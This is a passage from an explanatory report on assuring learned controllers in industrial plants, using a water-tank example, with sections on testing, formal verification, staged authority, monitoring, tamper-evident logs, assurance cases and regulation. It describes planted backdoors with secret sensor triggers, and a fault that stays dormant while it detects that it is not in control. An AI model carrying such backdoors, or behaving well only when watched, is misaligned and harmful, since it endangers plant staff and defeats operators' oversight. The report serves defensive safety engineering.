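These four rates are the upper limits for safety integrity levels 1 to 4, although passing the tests would not by itself qualify a controller for any of those levels. Only a simulator can run the larger numbers of tests. At a thousand times real speed, it could run 30,000 fillings of 17 minutes each in eight and a half hours.

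If one of the tests fails, the operator needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same bound of 1 in 10,000. The supplier will probably correct the fault, but the corrected controller is a different one, so its test count starts again at zero. The supplier also shouldn't see all the test cases, because a controller adjusted until it passes a known set may do worse on other cases.

The tests must be independent and resemble real service. Thirty thousand tank fillings that start from the same level with the same flows provide little more evidence than one. If they are run in a simulator that models the top of the tank incorrectly, the error affects all of them.

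Even perfect test results cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger never occurred during testing. Suppose a backdoor opens the inlet when the last digits of ten successive level readings, in millimetres, match a secret sequence. Sensor noise makes those digits practically random, so any ten successive readings have a one in ten billion chance of matching. A filling with 17 readings contains eight runs of ten, so 30,000 test fillings give 240,000 chances for a match. The probability that the trigger occurs at least once in those tests is about 1 in 42,000.

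The bound of 1 in 10,000 would still be correct as an average over ordinary conditions. But an attacker who can falsify the readings can produce the sequence deliberately and make the controller fail at any time.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can cover inputs that no test has tried. A program analyses the controller's arithmetic and tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a given range. Here is a very small neural controller for the tank, with invented weights:

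u = 50 − 100 × max(0, L − 3.3) + 0.2 × max(0, Q − 10)

The controller requests an inflow u, in litres per second, based on the level reading L, in metres, and the outflow reading Q, which lies between 0 and 30 litres per second. The operator wants proof that u never exceeds 10 when L is at least 3.8 m. At those levels, the second term in the controller's formula subtracts at least 50 and the last term adds at most 4, so the request never exceeds 4, which is within the limit of 10.

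Now suppose someone has planted another term:

40 × max(0, 1 − 100,000 × |Q − 17.317|)

The extra term adds as much as 40 litres per second to u, but only when the outflow reading is within 0.00001 of 17.317. Thirty thousand random tests would have about a 2% chance of hitting that interval. The verification program calculates its limit for u from the largest value each term can have, so the limit rises from 4 to 44 and the proof fails. The engineer then knows something is wrong without having to guess the trigger.

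A completed proof would hold even against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because it covers every input. But such a proof is hard to complete for a large network. Adding the largest values of thousands of terms gives a limit too loose to be useful, because those values can't all occur together, and an exact search can take far too long. A failed proof may therefore mean a backdoor or only a loose calculation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* reports severe scaling problems when engineers apply formal verification directly to large models, and recommends proving properties of the smaller components around the model instead.

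The proof also assumes that the sensor readings match the actual water level, so it does not protect against a false reading. It covers only the property that someone thought to specify.

### Giving the controller authority in steps

A new controller can run in parallel with the old one before it controls anything. It receives live readings, and the operator records the commands it would have given. With little effort, this can reveal mismatched units, missing sensors and odd reactions to real noise, which a simulator may not reproduce.

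Parallel running can miss serious faults because the old controller keeps correcting the plant. Suppose the new controller always requests 1 litre per second too much. The difference would look trivial in the record. But if the new controller were in charge and never corrected the error, water starting at 2.0 m would rise 0.36 m an hour and reach the rim in about five and a half hours. A planted fault could also stay inactive during this stage, because the level doesn't respond to the new controller's commands, which gives it enough information to detect that it isn't in control.

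The next step is to give the learned controller limited authority. The operator might let it change the old controller's command by at most 5 litres per second. If the old controller is holding the level steady at 2.0 m, the worst command then raises it by 0.03 m a minute, and staff have 67 minutes before an overflow instead of 17. The operator also sees for the first time how the plant responds to the learned controller's own decisions. A backdoor may still go unnoticed at this stage, but the limit reduces the damage it can do if triggered.

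Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends putting checks between an AI system and the equipment, according to Help Net Security. These checks reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value may change and flag anything outside the normal operating range. He also recommends that a person approve safety-related changes. Approval suits a set point that changes once a day, but not a valve that moves every minute, because the operator would soon approve everything without checking.

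The operator should write down the conditions for each increase in the controller's authority in advance, before anyone has an interest in protecting the savings it produces. Yokogawa introduced its controller at Fadhili in phases that followed a similar order, but it has not published the criteria for moving from one phase to the next.

Once the controller is in full service, evidence accumulates slowly. If it runs for T years without a serious fault, the upper bound on the rate of such faults is about 3 ÷ T per year. Four years without a serious fault are therefore consistent with a rate of one every 16 months, and it takes 30 such years to support a claim of less than one every ten years. Operators can pool records from several identical plants, but only if the plants run the same version of the controller under similar conditions.

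### Retraining and withdrawal

Retraining changes the controller, so evidence from the old version may not apply to the new one. If the operator retrains every day, as Luo and colleagues did with their cooling software, no version builds up more than a day of live service. The operator can repeat the simulator tests overnight, but can't rebuild the record of live operation that quickly.

A practical rule is to treat each new version of the controller as unapproved until the operator has tested it. The operator freezes the version in service, gives both versions the same recorded readings and examines every case where their commands differ by more than a set amount. The operator also repeats the simulator tests and any proofs for the new version, and adds some new tests, before giving it limited authority. These checks would catch a sudden change in ordinary behaviour but would probably miss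 a new backdoor, so the operator also needs a record of which data went into each version and who could alter that data.

An operator should decide how to withdraw the controller before giving it any authority. CISA and its partners ask owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI, and to keep a way to bypass or replace the AI. They also want contracts to specify when the operator can switch off AI features, and to require vendors to report signs that a product may give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Some devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so the contract should cover whether the device still works without one.

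If the operator withdraws a controller because of a suspected fault, staff should save the controller's weights, memory and recent inputs before restarting anything, because a restart can erase the evidence, as with Triton.

### Monitoring in service

A monitor can check whether the controller is meeting conditions it was not trained for. The simplest rule for the tank is to flag any level above 3.5 m, because the training records stop there. Averaging the readings reveals smaller shifts. Suppose the inflow readings in training averaged 50 litres per second with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 60 independent readings has a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √60, or about 0.26, so an average of 51 is almost four standard deviations above the training average. But neither check detects a trigger made up of readings that are normal one by one.

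The old controller can keep running as a reference, with a monitor comparing the predicted effects of the two controllers' commands. An alarm at every disagreement would be useless, because the learned controller's savings come from departing from the reference. Suppose the learned controller commands a flow of 50 litres per second and the reference commands 30. After five minutes, the first command would have raised the water level by 0.6 m and the second would have left it unchanged. That rise is harmless if the level starts at 2.0 m, but from 3.3 m it would take the water to 3.9 m, and the monitor should sound an alarm. The reference needs its own computer and, if possible, its own sensor, or one false reading will cause errors in both controllers.

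How often the safety layer intervenes is also useful evidence. If it normally corrects two commands a week and the corrections are independent, eight or more would occur by chance in about one week in 900. The operator should investigate such a jump even if the layer worked every time. The operator also has to record the reason for each intervention, because most of those in Rosenthal's distillation experiment came from a badly placed limit. A long period without interventions may mean that someone has disconnected the layer, which staff can check by sending it a command that it should refuse.

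All of this depends on records that the controller can't change. CISA and its partners advise keeping timestamped logs of the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators can then tell whether the AI, an operator or a control server moved a valve. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI system lasting access to the plant's network.

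Each log entry can include a cryptographic hash of the previous entry so that later changes can be detected. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash, and the last one will no longer match a copy stored elsewhere. The log should also include the controller's version and at least one independent measurement, because an unaltered log can still contain false readings.

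### Can staff still notice a fault and take over?

The evidence on this is discouraging, though little of it concerns learned controllers directly. At Buncefield, the displayed level stopped changing and nobody acted on it in time. At ENEOS, the staff who once questioned the AI's unfamiliar commands now trust it. Their trust is reasonable after years of good results, but it probably makes them less likely to question a strange command.

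CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They also urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Staff may then have little time to take over. If the tank's alarm sounds at 3.5 m and the water is rising at the usual 0.12 m a minute, it reaches the rim about four minutes later. If the inlet valve takes one minute to close, staff have about three minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and give the command. If the outlet pump has also stopped, the water reaches the rim in 100 seconds, which leaves them only 40 seconds. Manual takeover is therefore a reasonable defence against slow faults, but fast ones need an automatic trip.

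An operator who lists "staff take over" as a protection should have to show how long staff can run the plant by hand. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to an industry coalition's report that The IT Nerd (2026) cites in *New report urges stronger OT security*. These are respondents' own estimates, and a plant that can't manage two days may still manage the few hours it takes to restart a conventional controller.

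Drills can provide evidence that staff can catch the AI's failures and run the process without it. On a simulator, a trainer can, without warning, make the AI drift slowly or freeze the displayed level, then record how long staff take to notice and whether they regain control. In the plant, staff can run the process by hand for a shift at a quiet time. The agencies suggest teaching staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage readings or their own senses.

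The same statistical limits apply to tests of people too. A team that passes ten drills out of ten could still have a failure rate of about one in four, and staff who know a drill is coming will do better than they would on an ordinary night.

### An assurance case for the tank

An assurance case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim in the tank's case could be that, with the learned controller in service, the tank will overflow less than once in 1,000 years. The figures below are invented.

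| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the safety filter | wiring inspection, attempts to send commands by other routes | a forgotten maintenance connection |
| The filter keeps the water below 3.8 m, except about once in 10 years | calculation of permitted flows, tests on the real valve | a false level reading, or a pump that stops unnoticed |
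| The float switch then closes a separate valve in time, except once in 400 demands | a test every three months, with the closing time measured | a test that leaves the switch disabled |
| The filter and the float switch do not fail together | separate sensors, wiring, power and maintenance staff | one person or cause that affects both |
| Staff withdraw the controller if interventions increase | protected logs, drills | nobody reads the logs |

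None of these claims is that the learned controller is free of faults. Its 30,000 clean simulator runs would instead support the claim that it will rarely need the filter in ordinary conditions. That matters for production, but the safety argument should still hold if the controller has a backdoor.

The first three claims give one overflow in 10 × 400 = 4,000 years, comfortably better than the target. However, that multiplication depends on the fourth claim. Suppose a fraction β of the filter's failures also disable the float switch. The expected number of overflows per year is then

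0.1 × (β + (1 − β) ÷ 400)

If 1% of device failures disable both devices at once (β = 1%), the tank overflows about once in 800 years, which is too often to meet the target. If β is 10%, it overflows about once in 98 years. The assumption that the devices fail independently is therefore the weakest in the case. It is also the hardest to test, because the devices may work independently for decades before one contractor miscalibrates both. Adding an overflow pipe would greatly lower the estimated overflow rate, while better evidence about the learned controller would hardly change it.

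An assurance case can also be more convincing than its evidence justifies. A supplier who writes it has a reason to choose favourable evidence, and a neat table can hide a weak step in the argument. The operator should ask someone independent of the supplier to look for reasons each claim might be false, and should reopen the case after every retraining, plant change or unexplained intervention.

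### What is advice and what is law?

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. Its firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because AI may be unreliable and can make up plausible but false information. Under this guidance, a language model could still suggest set points while a fixed safety layer decides what is permitted, but it almost certainly should not decide whether a trip is necessary. The agencies also call it an open question whether methods for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

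For private infrastructure operators, CISA's publications are guidance rather than rules. Its binding directives apply only to certain federal agencies, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* explains. The coalition says no directive yet sets minimum practices for industrial equipment, even for those agencies. The monitoring standard for US grid operators described earlier is binding, but it covers network traffic, not the quality of an AI controller.

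NIST's guide to OT security is advice too. The 2023 edition is still the latest final version. NIST released a draft of the next edition on 21 September 2026, and the comment period closed on 30 November. *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NIST had proposed in January to add guidance on AI and machine learning. The September announcement's list of main changes doesn't mention AI or machine learning, although the draft may cover them.

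The EU's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and protect the system against attacks such as the poisoning of training data. Operators must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

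It is less clear whether a controller like the tank's would count. It would fit the Act's definition of a safety component, which includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But the Act's preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A controller that simply runs the inlet may fall outside that description. Chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, though AI in some of their machinery could be high-risk under another part of the Act.

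The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An operator should check which date is in force before relying on the later one.

### Can anyone certify a learned component?

IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels, binds an operator only where a law, regulator or contract requires it. Its current edition dates from 2010. The final vote on the first part of a new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November, but that part is not yet in force. The software part reached the final-draft stage on 1 June, according to IEC. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

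The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI, which it divides into software technology classes. Roughly, engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. In an earlier draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment, the first part of the standard covered class I. It covered class II only in combination with a separate ISO/IEC specification, TS 22440, and did not cover class III.

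The draft also noted that safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer even though the neural network running on it has no rating. An operator should ask which part the certificate covers.

TS 22440 is still incomplete. Part 3, which gives examples, was only a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on 11 April 2026. The specification builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

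People who want a route to certification argue that the lack of one holds back useful technology. In its case for the new specification, BSI says that existing safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. A small network with fixed weights and a narrow task is also not very different from other software. Engineers can state what it must do, test it heavily, and perhaps prove its most important properties, as with the two-term controller above.

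Sceptics reply that these methods don't extend to the models companies increasingly want to use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues against making a large model the trusted core of a physical system. It recommends that engineers certify the system around the model, and lists certification over a system's whole life as an unsolved research problem. CISA and its partners also caution that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

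The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different systems. Certification looks realistic for a small, frozen network, but not yet for a language model or a controller that retrains every night. For most plants, certifying the conventional safety layer is the better choice, because engineers already know how to do it and the certificate stays valid when the controller changes.

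Neither route would certify that a controller has no backdoor. According to IEC, the standard covers malicious action only in its requirements for hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to other standards for security. A certified controller could therefore still contain a backdoor that someone planted through its training data.
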